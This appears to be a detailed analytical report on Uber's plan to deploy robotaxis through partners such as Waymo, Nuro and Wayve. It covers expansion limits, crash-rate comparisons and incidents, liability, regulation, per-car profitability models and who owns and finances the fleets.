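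A self-driving system that works well in one place needs new tests in the next, and its developer needs local approval. A car that has learned to drive in Dallas has to cope with left-hand traffic and narrower streets in London. Khosrowshahi said on Uber's call in August that AVs "have to be deployed market by market". Wayve's cars needed private-hire licences in London before they could carry Uber's customers.

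Uber argues that every launch makes the next one faster, because it learns how to run a fleet and builds relationships with city officials. This is probably true of the work Uber does itself, but lessons that WeRide learns in Riyadh don't make Wayve's driving software any safer in Tokyo. Waymo can use the same driving system in each new city, while Uber's partners each have to prove their own. Having many partners protects Uber if one fails, but a dozen companies have to repeat much of the same testing.

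Depots become a bigger problem as the fleets grow. A hundred robotaxis need parking, staff to clean and repair them, and chargers close enough to busy areas that the cars don't spend hours driving empty. Charging 50 of them at once at 50 kilowatts each requires 2.5 megawatts, and a grid connection of that size can take a long time to arrange. At 100 cars per depot, Uber and its fleet partners would need 20 depots for the 2,000 cars planned for 2027 and 1,200 depots for 120,000 cars.

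Manufacturing will probably become the main limit around 2029, when the growth paths require 10,000 or more new cars a year. By then Uber will depend on Lucid's Midsize, Rivian's R2 and whichever car uses Waabi's software. None of those robotaxis is in production today.

### How good are Uber's forecasts?

Uber has made mixed progress toward its city targets. In November 2025 it expected to have AVs in at least 10 cities by the end of 2026, TipRanks reported, and it later raised the figure to as many as 15. Service in Dallas and Dubai began within weeks of the original forecast, but in August 2026 Uber was three cities short of its original target of 10.

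In October 2025, Uber and Nvidia said their expansion towards 100,000 autonomous vehicles would start in 2027, but they set no date for finishing it. S&P Global wrote in April that Uber intended to have that many "by 2027". Uber now forecasts a fleet one-fiftieth that size for the end of that year, but the apparent miss is mostly due to the difference in wording.

Uber's older plans for large fleets went badly. Motional paused its commercial service less than two years into its ten-year agreement with Uber. The closest precedent for the 120,000 is a deal Uber and Volvo announced in November 2017, under which Uber would buy up to 24,000 SUVs between 2019 and 2021 and fit them with its own self-driving system. Uber sold its self-driving unit in January 2021 without ever opening a driverless service.

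The Volvo figure was a maximum, so Uber could drop most of the planned purchase when the technology wasn't ready. Uber's contract with Rivian is firmer because it includes minimum purchases, but those also depend on Rivian first producing a self-driving car.

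## How do safety and regulation limit the plan?

The best available evidence shows that Waymo's robotaxis crash much less often than human drivers. But most of the cars in Uber's plan will use other developers' systems, and those companies haven't published enough data for the same comparison. Regulators also care about failures that seldom cause a crash, such as blocking an ambulance. They can restrict a service within days, as California did to Waymo in November 2026.

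### How safe are Waymo's cars?

The latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Do time of day and day of week matter* by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, covers 127 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver, up to September 2025. It compares the cars' crashes with those of human drivers in the counties around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. It is Waymo's own research, though the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* has accepted it, according to Awan (2026), in *Waymo research*.

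| Type of crash | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% lower | 77% to 88% lower |
| Airbag deployment | 86% lower | 80% to 93% lower |
| Serious or fatal injury | 90% lower | 78% to 100% lower |

To build the human benchmark, the researchers took each county's crashes and miles driven in 2023 and used traffic data to estimate how many of those miles people drove at each hour. They then weighted the human figures to match where and when Waymo's cars drive. The weighting matters because people crash two to six times as often as average between midnight and 4 a.m., when robotaxis are unusually busy. The weighting raised the human crash rate by 41% to 71%, but even without it, Waymo's rate of injury crashes would be about 69% to 75% lower than the human rate.

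The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, independently reached a similar conclusion. AV companies had to report even minor scrapes, so IIHS researchers read the crash reports filed from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers over about 50 million miles, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

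The IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable. The whole calculation is based on only 64 driverless crashes and on mileage supplied by Waymo.

Waymo has since published figures for 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. The human figure includes unreported injury crashes, estimated at 32% of the total. Without those, it would be about 2.6, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. In Austin and Atlanta, where people can book a Waymo only through Uber, the published rates imply about 18 injury crashes in nearly 30 million miles, compared with about 124 for human drivers over the same distance.

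Some critics think the average driver is too easy a standard, because the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* (2026) argues for comparing robotaxis with newer cars that have driver-assistance systems. An earlier study of insurance claims, covering 25.3 million miles, made this comparison. Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than drivers of the latest cars and 92% fewer than drivers in general, according to a summary in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The older cars in the average therefore seem to account for little of the gap.

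Deaths are harder to compare because, at the average American rate, only three or four would occur over the distance Waymo has covered. CleanTechnica's *Why autonomous vehicles need billions of miles* (2025) argues that proving safety across many environments will take billions of miles. Waymo's comparisons also leave out freeways, where its cars had problems in late 2026.

### Does Waymo's record apply to Uber's other partners?

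Waymo's results are very limited evidence about Wayve, WeRide or Nuro, which have their own software, sensors and rules for when remote staff should help a car. Cruise, the former robotaxi unit of General Motors, drove on many of the same San Francisco streets as Waymo. In October 2023, one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors later left the robotaxi business.

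Robotaxi companies must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, but they don't have to report how far their cars drive. Crash counts alone don't show how safe the cars are, because ten crashes would be a good record over 10 million miles but a terrible one over 100,000. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that only Waymo shares its mileage voluntarily.

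*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares types of crash instead of crash rates to get around the missing mileage data. In serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle from behind about 12% as often as another vehicle hit them, while for human drivers the two are equally common. Without the largest operator, the figure was 14%, which is mildly encouraging about the other operators. But that sample was too small to rule out any figure from 0% to 45%, and much of it presumably came from Cruise. The method also can't show whether a company's cars crash more often overall.

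Uber's partners will struggle to prove that their cars are safe with small fleets, even if they publish their mileage. A fleet of 50 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would cover about 1.8 million miles in a year. Human drivers would have about seven injury crashes over that distance, at the rate in Waymo's data. If the fleet had only three, its cars might be much safer than people, but a fleet no safer than people would do as well about one year in eleven. With a dozen developers running fleets this size, at least one might easily get such a result by luck.

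Motional, which Hyundai owns, is now the second American developer to carry Uber's passengers without operators. It has started a fully driverless service on Uber in Las Vegas, according to *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas* (Broderick, 2026). Uber could help outsiders judge such services because its app records the length of every paid trip, but its partners would need to report the miles their cars drive empty.

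### What has gone wrong?

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. A video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around one, and NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025. Waymo finished updating its software on 17 November and filed a formal recall in December, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026). *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the recall covered 3,067 cars. The cars could stay on the road because the recall was for a software fix.

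The update may not have fixed the problem. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The regulator hasn't decided whether the update was inadequate. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, which may mean later changes helped. But police can cite a car only if somebody notices the violation, so a lack of citations is weaker evidence than a record of how the cars behaved near buses.

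In early March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, The Verge Today reports. Such incidents rarely appear in the federal crash data, so Waymo's safety figures don't reflect them. In November, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars because some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company was still working on a remedy at the end of the month.

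Power failures have caused the opposite problem, with cars staying put when they should move. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stalled at junctions where the traffic lights had gone dark, and the company suspended its service. Waymo said its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. Stopping when unsure helps a car avoid a crash, but hundreds of cars stopping at once can block a city's streets. Waymo said it would give its cars information about outages so that they could proceed more decisively.

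In the most severe recent restriction, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November 2026, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo's cars had entered closed lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November, and three more cars drove into a construction zone on Highway 101 near San Francisco on 9 November. Another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

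Waymo stopped using freeways throughout the country after the closed-lane incidents, although nobody was hurt in them. Austin was one of the five areas where it had been driving on freeways (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*), so the pause affects a city where Uber supplies the passengers. Waymo's second November recall also covers the entire fleet, and the remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways.

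A fault in shared software can affect every car a developer operates. A restriction on Waymo wouldn't stop Motional's cars in Las Vegas, but working with a dozen developers also makes it more likely that one of them will have a serious failure. The public may not distinguish between developers when people book all the cars through the same app.

### Who pays when a robotaxi crashes?

The United States has no single federal rule that assigns liability for a robotaxi crash. State courts can apply ordinary negligence law, which covers a company's failure to take reasonable care, and product liability law, which covers defects in the car or its software. An injured person may sue several companies at once.

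| Company | Why it might be liable |
|---|---|
| AV developer | Its software failed to recognise a cyclist |
| Carmaker | The brakes didn't respond to the software's command |
| Fleet partner | It sent out a car with worn tyres or a dirty sensor |
| Uber | It owned the car, or sent it somewhere it wasn't allowed to operate |

Uber doesn't appear to have published how its contracts divide these costs. Often, one company's insurer pays the victim and then tries to recover the money from whoever was at fault. Contracts can also require one company to cover another's losses. For example, if a court awarded $2 million and found the software at fault, the software's developer might owe all of it even though the claim first went to the car's owner.

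Owning robotaxis could increase Uber's legal liability. Uber has often argued that it isn't responsible for the actions of drivers who work for themselves, but it can't make that argument about a driverless car that it owns and operates. Uber also helps developers with insurance, which may leave it or its insurers with more of the risk.

Insurers have trouble pricing that risk when a developer is new or moves to a new city. They usually blend the developer's claims record with the average for similar businesses, and give the record more weight as the miles accumulate. If the average cost of claims were 20 cents a mile and the developer's record suggested 5 cents, a 10% weight on the record would give a price of 18.5 cents before the insurer's expenses, and a 90% weight would give 6.5 cents. Waymo should therefore pay less for insurance than most of Uber's other partners, even if their cars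 are equally safe, because it has a longer record.

Britain has a simpler system for victims. Under a law passed in 2018, the insurer of a self-driving car pays for injuries the car causes and can then pursue the developer or carmaker. The European Union is also making it easier to claim against developers. Its new product liability rules treat software as a product and apply to products sold from 9 December 2026.

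### Where can Uber expand?

In the United States, NHTSA regulates how manufacturers build cars, and the states decide whether the cars may drive themselves on public roads. Lucid's Gravity has a steering wheel and pedals, so it can meet the ordinary federal standards. Zoox's vehicle has neither and needs an exemption, which federal law has limited to 2,500 vehicles a year per manufacturer. Proposals in Congress since 2017 would have raised the limit, in some cases to 100,000. Axios reported in July 2026 that AV legislation was stalled, and any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced.

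A federal rule on Chinese technology is a firmer barrier. In January 2025 the Commerce Department banned the sale of connected cars with Chinese or Russian self-driving software, starting with the 2027 model year. A similar ban on some communications hardware starts with the 2030 models. Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide are all Chinese companies, so they would need special permission to supply new robotaxis for Uber's American cities. Uber is using them in Europe and the Gulf instead, and in the US it depends more on Waymo, Motional, Nuro and developers that haven't yet launched there.

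State rules on driverless taxis differ widely. Texas doesn't let its cities make their own rules for AVs, so a company that meets the state's requirements can start service in Austin, Dallas or Houston. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew a proposal in February 2026 that would have allowed driverless taxis outside New York City. New Jersey and Washington DC were still debating their rules in the summer. Uber's 120,000 vehicles will be worth less to it if the densest cities on the East Coast stay closed to robotaxis.

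Britain passed a general law on self-driving vehicles in 2024 and planned to bring it fully into force in the second half of 2027, but ministers decided to allow pilot services from spring 2026. A company that wants to carry passengers without a driver needs a national permit and, in London, the consent of Transport for London, which licenses the city's taxis. Wayve's cars received London private-hire licences in August, according to Uber. Tech Brew's *Uber's long road to robotaxis* reports that Uber has since begun offering robotaxi rides there. A private-hire licence covers the vehicle, so it doesn't by itself show that the car can run without a safety operator.

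The EU sets technical standards for the vehicles, while each member country decides where and how they may operate. Permission to operate in Zagreb therefore doesn't let Uber operate in Munich. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles also limited approvals to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. That would be plenty for Uber's first European services but far too few for a fleet of tens of thousands, unless the EU raises the limit or Uber uses many different models.

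Abu Dhabi and Dubai have moved faster because their governments want robotaxis and have transport authorities that can approve them across a whole city. Dubai aims for a quarter of all journeys to be autonomous by 2030. Companies there deal with fewer authorities than in the US. But crashes in the Gulf don't go into NHTSA's database, so American regulators and researchers will learn less from WeRide's driving there than from the same number of miles in Texas.

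### Is slower regulation good for safety, or for Uber?

Khosrowshahi argues that AV companies should negotiate with local governments before expanding. On Uber's August call, he compared robotaxis to data centres, which he said some AI companies had pushed through too quickly, causing a public backlash. He also said that AVs must not block Washington's streets when a presidential motorcade is passing. He thinks rules that address such problems at the start are more likely to last.

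Uber had made a similar case in a May policy paper. The paper favours keeping a hybrid network of drivers and robotaxis for many years, according to Axios' *Uber tries a different playbook with robotaxi policy push* (2026). It also warns that a badly managed launch could strain a city's streets and create new tensions.

Popa (2026), in *Uber lobbies to force robotaxis onto its app*, reports that Uber has been lobbying Washington DC and New Jersey to require any robotaxi service to offer human drivers on the same platform. One New Jersey draft would have human drivers handle 85% of rides for three years. Uber also opposed a bill in Washington that would let robotaxis operate without a safety operator. Popa argues that these rules would slow Waymo and force competitors to go through Uber.

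The New Jersey draft would restrict Waymo more than Uber. For every 1,000 rides in its robotaxis, Waymo would have to arrange almost 5,700 with human drivers. It has no such drivers, but it could recruit them or work with a company such as Uber. Uber already has the drivers, and robotaxis provide such a small share of its trips that the limit wouldn't affect it for years.

NHTSA's school-bus inquiry and the freeway ban show that Khosrowshahi's safety concerns are real. But a quota for human drivers wouldn't make robotaxis better at stopping for school buses, and delay would do harm if the cars are safer than human drivers. At the rates Waymo publishes for Atlanta, its cars had nearly 50 fewer injury crashes there than human drivers would have had over the same distance. A rule requiring every developer to publish its mileage would address safety more directly. IIHS has recommended one, and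 Waymo supports better reporting. Uber's other partners would have to do more to comply, because they would have to show how often their own cars crash.

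## Can a robotaxi make money on Uber?

A robotaxi that stays busy can probably make money on Uber at today's fares. In the example below, a $75,000 car that completes 25 trips a day earns its owner about $30,000 a year, and it breaks even at about 14 trips a day. Most of the costs in the example are assumptions, because Uber and its partners have disclosed few of them. The profit excludes what developers spend on building the technology. Uber's robotaxi business as a whole was still losing money in late 2025.

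### The sums for one car

The yearly profit on a robotaxi is:

(trips per day × average fare × days in service) − (Uber's share + depreciation + financing + energy + cleaning and maintenance + depot + remote assistance + insurance + software fee)

The best available figure for daily trips per AV on Uber is Khosrowshahi's range, from the mid-20s to the low 30s. Fares for the six Portland trips in the Consumer Reports test averaged $21. Uber estimates that robotaxi rides in Los Angeles cost about 20% less than UberX, its standard service, so the example uses a fare of $17. Uber's worldwide average in the third quarter of 2026 was about $14.60 a trip, based on secwatch.observer's figures, but that includes deliveries and countries where rides are much cheaper.

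The example assumes that the car works 330 days a year and drives eight miles per trip. Some of those miles earn nothing because robotaxis are unlikely to avoid driving empty between fares, as S&P Global points out.

| Cost | What it covers | Assumption | Yearly cost at 25 trips a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's share | Finding the rider, pricing, payment | 20% of the fare | $28,050 |
| Depreciation | The car's loss of value | $75,000 over five years, no resale value | $15,000 |
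| Financing | Interest, or the return investors expect | 8% on the average unpaid balance | $3,000 |
| Energy | Electricity for the motors and computers | 10 cents a mile | $6,600 |
| Cleaning and maintenance | Cleaners, tyres, repairs | $20 a day plus 10 cents a mile | $13,200 |
| Depot | Parking space and chargers | $5,000 a year | $5,000 |
| Remote assistance | Staff who help a stuck car | One person at $30 an hour for 20 cars, 16 hours a day | $7,920 |
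| Insurance | Injuries and damage | $1.80 a trip | $14,850 |
| Software fee | The developer's driving system | 25 cents a mile | $16,500 |

Only the car's price comes directly from Uber. Uber's 20% share is based on what it says it keeps on American rides after insurance. The insurance figure is about half what Gridwise's estimate for ordinary rides implies for a $17 fare. A developer with Waymo's safety record might pay less for insurance, and a new one might pay more.

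| Trips per day | Fares per year | Costs per year | Profit per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | $84,150 | $81,080 | $3,070 |
| 25 | $140,250 | $110,120 | $30,130 |
| 30 | $168,300 | $124,640 | $43,660 |

Each additional daily trip is worth about $2,700 a year, because the car, the depot and the remote staff cost the same however many passengers the car carries. The result for 30 trips a day is slightly optimistic, because at that pace the car would cover almost 400,000 miles in five years. If it wore out after 330,000, depreciation would rise by $3,000 a year.

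### How easily could the profit disappear?

The price of the car is uncertain because Khosrowshahi didn't say whether his range of $70,000 to $80,000 includes the self-driving equipment. A Gravity with Nuro's sensors and computers would fit that range only at a large discount, but $75,000 could be the price of a complete Midsize robotaxi. If each car cost $57,000, as the Financial Times's minimum figure for the Lucid order implies, the break-even point would fall to about 12 trips a day.

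The other assumptions matter more. The table changes one at a time, except in the second-last row.

| Change to the example | Break-even trips per day | Yearly profit at 25 trips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | $30,100 |
| Self-driving equipment costs another $25,000 | 16 | $24,100 |
| Uber keeps 30% of the fare | 17 | $16,100 |
| Software costs 50 cents a mile | 18 | $13,600 |
| One remote employee for every five cars | 23 | $6,400 |
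| Average fare of $12 | 27 | Loss of $2,900 |
| Extra equipment cost, 30% share and 50-cent software together | 29 | Loss of $6,400 |
| Safety operator aboard, at $30 an hour | 72 | Loss of $128,300 |

A robotaxi with a safety operator can't make money at any plausible number of trips, because it has all the costs of both a driver and a robotaxi. Several of Uber's services began with safety operators, so some losses in the early years are unavoidable.

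The fare is the biggest risk once the operators have gone. If several companies put thousands of robotaxis into the same city, they will probably compete on price. The example car needs $12.40 a trip to cover its costs at 25 trips a day. Uber's price cuts on human-driven rides also limit robotaxi fares. On Uber's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), management said it expected to fund those cuts with hundreds of millions of dollars in US insurance savings.

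The software fee also has to cover the developer's engineering costs, so a robotaxi can be profitable years before the company that made its software is. At 25 trips a day, a developer would collect $16,500 a year from each car, or $33 million from a fleet of 2,000. A developer that spent $500 million a year on its driving system would need about 30,000 cars to cover that cost.

### How does that compare with a human driver?

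Removing the driver saves the cost of labour, including the time drivers spend waiting for requests, but the robotaxi's owner has to pay for the car, fuel, cleaning and repairs, which drivers otherwise cover. Wages for cleaners, depot workers and remote staff offset part of that saving. The owner also has to pay for parking, because the car can't be kept free at a driver's home.

The next table divides a $17 fare for a human-driven trip and for a robotaxi trip. The driver's 53% is the share Mohamed Drissi received in the Portland test, and the 21% for insurance on the human-driven trip is Gridwise's national average.

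| Where the $17 goes | Human driver | Robotaxi at 25 trips a day |
|---|---|---|
| Driver, who pays for the car and its upkeep | $9.00 | None |
| Car, energy, upkeep, depot, remote staff and software | Paid by the driver | $8.15 |
| Insurance | $3.57 | $1.80 |
| Uber, before its own costs | $4.43 | $3.40 |
| Profit for the robotaxi's owner | None | $3.65 |

Replacing the driver saves only 85 cents a trip. Almost half of the owner's profit comes from cheaper insurance, and $1.03 of it comes from assuming that Uber takes less than it does from a human-driven ride. If the robotaxi makes fewer than about 21 trips a day, paying a driver costs less than running it. The true threshold may be slightly lower, because Drissi's short pickups reduced his pay.

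The difference is greatest when business is slow. If demand halves, drivers bear much of the loss through longer unpaid waits, and some go home. A robotaxi's owner still has to pay for the car and the depot.

### Why peaks and troughs matter

Uber reports that demand in Austin on a typical Monday is about 45% of Saturday's, and that the quietest hours of a day have about 5% as many trips as the week's busiest hours. Suppose a company buys just enough robotaxis to serve all of Saturday's riders, and each car completes 30 trips that day. On Monday the same cars would average 13.5 trips, slightly below the break-even point in the example. If the company bought 45% as many cars and left the remaining riders to human drivers, each robotaxi could make 30 trips on both days.

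Demand varies even more within a day. A company with enough robotaxis to meet demand in Austin's busiest hour would need only about one in 20 of them in the quietest hour.

The last cars a company adds to meet the peak are therefore much less profitable than the first. A car that worked only on Friday and Saturday evenings might make 24 trips a week. In the example, those trips would contribute about $10,200 a year, compared with $23,000 for depreciation, financing and the depot. The car would need an average fare of nearly $30 to cover those three costs, not counting cleaning or remote assistance. Uber can instead raise prices a little and attract drivers who already own cars.

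This is the best argument for mixing robotaxis with drivers, and Uber has some evidence that the mix works. It estimated in February 2026 that AVs in Austin and Atlanta completed about 30% more trips a day than those in other major AV markets, and more than twice as many as those in Los Angeles. If the Austin and Atlanta cars averaged 25 trips a day, cars in Los Angeles would average fewer than 12.5 and lose money under the example's assumptions. Uber also says its advantage held as it added cars and enlarged the service areas.

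These are Uber's estimates of its competitors' business, and other differences between the cities could explain part of the gap. Los Angeles is spread out, so its robotaxis may spend longer on each trip and drive farther between passengers.

Uber also decides which car gets each trip, so when it has a few hundred robotaxis and many more drivers, it can keep the robotaxis busy by offering them trips first. That becomes harder once there are enough robotaxis to meet most of the demand in quiet hours. The result in Austin and Atlanta is therefore good evidence about small fleets, but weaker evidence about the tens of thousands of cars Uber's partners have promised.

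On Uber's *Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), Khosrowshahi also said that the average Waymo on Uber completed more trips per day than 99% of drivers. This is less impressive than it sounds, because many drivers work for only a few hours, while a robotaxi can run from early morning until late at night. It needs those long hours for its owner to recover the cost of an expensive car.

### Fares, waiting times and demand

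Robotaxi rides can be cheaper or more expensive than human-driven ones, depending on the city. Uber estimated in February that the average robotaxi fare was at least 15% higher than the fare for an equivalent UberX trip in San Francisco and about 20% lower in Los Angeles. San Francisco's robotaxis also completed about twice as many trips a day as those in Los Angeles.

Together those differences can turn a small loss into a large profit for the owner. At a 15% premium to the $21 Portland fare, a trip would cost about $24. A car making 25 such trips a day would earn about $76,000 a year in the example, while one making 12.5 trips at $17 would lose about $3,700. Depots and labour probably cost more in San Francisco than the example allows, but not by nearly enough to close the gap. Uber argues that investors shouldn't expect the same results elsewhere, because San Francisco has unusually favourable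 conditions, with high incomes, dense neighbourhoods, short trips and mild weather. By that reasoning, they shouldn't expect the results of Uber's own Bay Area launch to be repeated elsewhere either.

Part of the premium may come from novelty, which Uber expects to fade. For now, Uber can't easily charge a premium in Austin or Atlanta, because riders there don't choose between a Waymo and a human driver. Uber plans to let customers select an AV directly, which should make it clearer whether they will pay extra for one.

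Waits are shorter on the mixed network, according to Uber's figures. In San Francisco, riders using AV companies' own apps waited at least 25% longer on average than Uber's riders in the last quarter of 2025. AVs on Uber in Austin and Atlanta arrived about 25% sooner than AVs in other major markets. The San Francisco comparison is probably more useful because it covers a single city, but an AV company could shorten its waits by adding cars, though more of them would then sit idle in quiet hours.

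Uber also argues that robotaxis increase the total demand for rides. In the third quarter of 2025, its business in Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta grew more than twice as fast as in the rest of the United States. Khosrowshahi told analysts that it was "too soon to tell" whether robotaxis had caused the growth. Uber's trips in San Francisco also grew faster than in the rest of the country in 2025, although Uber had no robotaxis there. This could be because robotaxis attract new riders to every service, but local economic growth could also explain it.

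If robotaxis bring in new riders, Uber could benefit even when it makes little on the robotaxi trip, because some of those riders will later take a human-driven ride or order a meal. The robotaxi's owner gets nothing from those purchases unless its contract with Uber gives it a share.

### Who gets the money?

The main difficulty with Uber's offer is the one raised by Neel Mehta, the investor who doubts whether the economics will appeal to AV companies after Uber's cut. By the example's rough figures, a car that completed 18 trips a day on its owner's app, about Waymo's fleet average, would earn about $31,400 a year with no cut going to Uber, before the cost of running the app.

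If joining Uber raised the number of trips by 30%, in line with Uber's claim, the car would complete 23.4 trips a day. With Uber keeping 20% of each fare, the owner would make $25,800, which is $5,600 less than it would make with its own app, before the cost of running that app. The owner would still come out ahead by joining if its app cost more than about 94 cents a trip to run, which seems likely for a small company that has to pay for advertising, customer support and card fees. If Uber kept 30%, the owner would make only $12,700, and joining would be better only if its own app cost more than $3.15 a trip. An established company such as Waymo could probably run one for less.

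A 20% share therefore looks attractive to a new developer and marginal to a large one, while 30% would be hard to justify to either. Uber has not disclosed what it charges, which probably varies by partner.

The split also depends on who takes the risk that a car won't be busy. Khosrowshahi described three payment models in August 2025 and expected Uber to use all of them over the following five years.

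- Under a fixed payment, which he called the merchant model, Uber pays the partner a set amount per trip or per day and keeps whatever the riders pay. The partner's income is predictable, and Uber loses money if fares don't cover the payment.
- Under a commission, or agency model, Uber and the partner share each fare, much as Uber and its drivers do. Both earn less when demand is weak.
- Under a licence, Uber or a financing partner owns the car and pays the developer for its software by the month or by the mile. The owner takes most of the risk and keeps most of the gain.

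The table shows what Uber would make per car per day at a $17 fare under three arrangements: a fixed payment of $300 a day, a 20% commission, and a car that Uber owns and runs at the costs in the example. These figures don't subtract Uber's spending on its app, support and marketing.

| Trips per day | Fixed payment | Commission | Licence, with Uber as owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Loss of $130 | $34 | $2 |
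| 15 | Loss of $45 | $51 | $60 |
| 25 | $125 | $85 | $176 |
| 30 | $210 | $102 | $234 |

Commission is the safest of the three for Uber, and the most like its existing business with drivers. A fixed payment could help Uber win partners. Khosrowshahi argued that Uber has more demand than anyone else and can promise revenue that competitors can't match. But Uber could lose money if it promises too much. A partner paid by the day also has little reason to care how many trips its cars complete, so Uber would presumably need the contract to specify how many hours the cars must be available.

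The Lucid cars and Rivian's robotaxis are due to run under licences. Prashanth Mahendra-Rajah, then Uber's finance chief, said in August 2025 that the Lucid and Nuro deal would "probably yield better economics" than partnerships in which Uber doesn't buy the cars. The example supports him if the cars are busy. At 25 trips a day Uber would make about twice as much as from commission, but at 10 it would make almost nothing. Uber would also have to pay $75,000 for each car, or persuade someone else to.

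### When does Uber expect to make a profit?

Uber hasn't given a date for when robotaxis will become profitable. Mahendra-Rajah said in August 2025 that "AVs today are not profitable", and three months later Khosrowshahi told analysts he expected this to remain true "for a few years".

He sounded more confident in February 2026. On Uber's *Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2026), he said the deals Uber was signing would have positive economics "at scale" and that Uber was already getting "good positive margins". The second remark seems to conflict with his November forecast. He may have meant that the contracts leave Uber a margin on each trip once a fleet is large enough, while the business still loses money on launches, half-empty depots and safety operators. His claim about economics at scale also assumes current fares, but Uber expects more robotaxis to make rides cheaper.

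Krishnamurthy still gave no estimate in August 2026. Martin Szumski, the Morningstar analyst, left his valuation of Uber at $76 a share in November. He was optimistic about deliveries but uncertain how quickly Uber would deploy AVs, in what form, and with what economics. S&P Global expects operating costs to fall and profitability to improve as the fleet matures, despite the expense of owning and maintaining vehicles.

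Uber is confident mainly because of its own history. Khosrowshahi says Uber has introduced 10 or 15 products at a loss, including motorcycle taxis and shared rides, and improved their margins as more customers and drivers joined. He compares robotaxis with those products and says profits from premium rides can pay for the early losses.

The comparison is reasonable for the cost of finding riders, which should fall as a service becomes familiar, but less so for the cost of the cars. Uber's earlier products mostly used drivers' own vehicles, so Uber could reduce its losses by cutting discounts and bonuses. It can't cut the depreciation on a robotaxi it has already bought. In a city where the cars average 12 trips a day, Uber would keep losing money until it found more riders or moved some of the cars elsewhere.

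## Who will own, run and finance the cars?

Uber expects to buy some robotaxis itself at first and to pass most of the ownership to outside investors later, which would return it to running a marketplace for other people's cars. On Uber's February 2026 call, Krishnamurthy said the company would make some purchases "in the first few years" and that he expected "asset owners" to take over the commitments in time.

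### Who loses money if the cars stand idle?

The owner normally bears the loss when a car earns too little, but a contract can shift some of it to another company.

| Owner | If the cars stand idle | If they become outdated or resell for little |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | Uber still pays for the cars and depots | Uber writes down their value |
| Fleet partner | The partner loses, unless Uber pays it a fixed amount | The partner loses, and so do its lenders if it can't repay them |
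| AV developer | The developer loses, but it may be able to use the cars on its own app | The developer loses, but it controls when new equipment replaces the old |
| Outside investors | Shareholders lose first, then lenders | The same, unless another company has promised to buy the cars back |

Robotaxis wear out quickly. A car that makes 25 eight-mile trips a day, 330 days a year, covers nearly 200,000 miles in three years. If it cost $75,000 and the owner spread that cost evenly over five years, its book value after three years would still be $30,000. Selling it then for $10,000 would mean a loss of $20,000, or $20 million on a fleet of 1,000.

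An owner that didn't develop the driving system also risks losing support for it. If Nuro went out of business or stopped updating its software, Uber's Lucid robotaxis might be mechanically sound but unable to carry passengers without a human driver. A developer that owns its cars can at least decide how long to support them.

### Fleet partners and depots

Uber already works with companies that own fleets of ordinary cars. Khosrowshahi said in February that some banks and private equity firms were lending to these fleet partners, which usually buy electric cars, and that the partners would move on to AVs. He said their work was to run, clean, charge and repair the cars, but didn't name any of the partners.

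The arrangements differ by city. In Austin and Atlanta, Waymo supplies the cars and Uber is responsible for cleaning and repairing them. In Dallas, Avride probably owns the cars, since it launched the service there and Fintool, a financial research site, lists a "partner-owned fleet". In the Bay Area, Nuro owns the test cars, but Uber and its fleet partners will own the commercial ones. Belcourt, an automated summary of Uber's first-quarter results, mentions the car-rental company Hertz and, for financing, the bank Santander in its notes on Uber's autonomous-vehicle business. That is weak evidence that either has a role in running or paying for robotaxis.

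Whoever runs the cars needs a depot, which is a car park with chargers, cleaners and mechanics. A robotaxi that covers 200 miles a day and gets three miles from each kilowatt-hour needs about 67 kilowatt-hours a day, which takes 80 minutes on a 50-kilowatt charger. One charger could serve four cars during a six-hour lull at night, so a fleet of 100 would need about 25 chargers. Staff would have to swap the cars at the chargers, unless the cars could park themselves and a machine could plug them in.

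While a car is parked, cleaners can mop up spilled drinks, collect lost phones and wipe the sensors. Mechanics check the tyres and brakes. They may also have to recalibrate a camera or lidar after replacing it, because a sensor that points slightly the wrong way can give the wrong position for a pedestrian.

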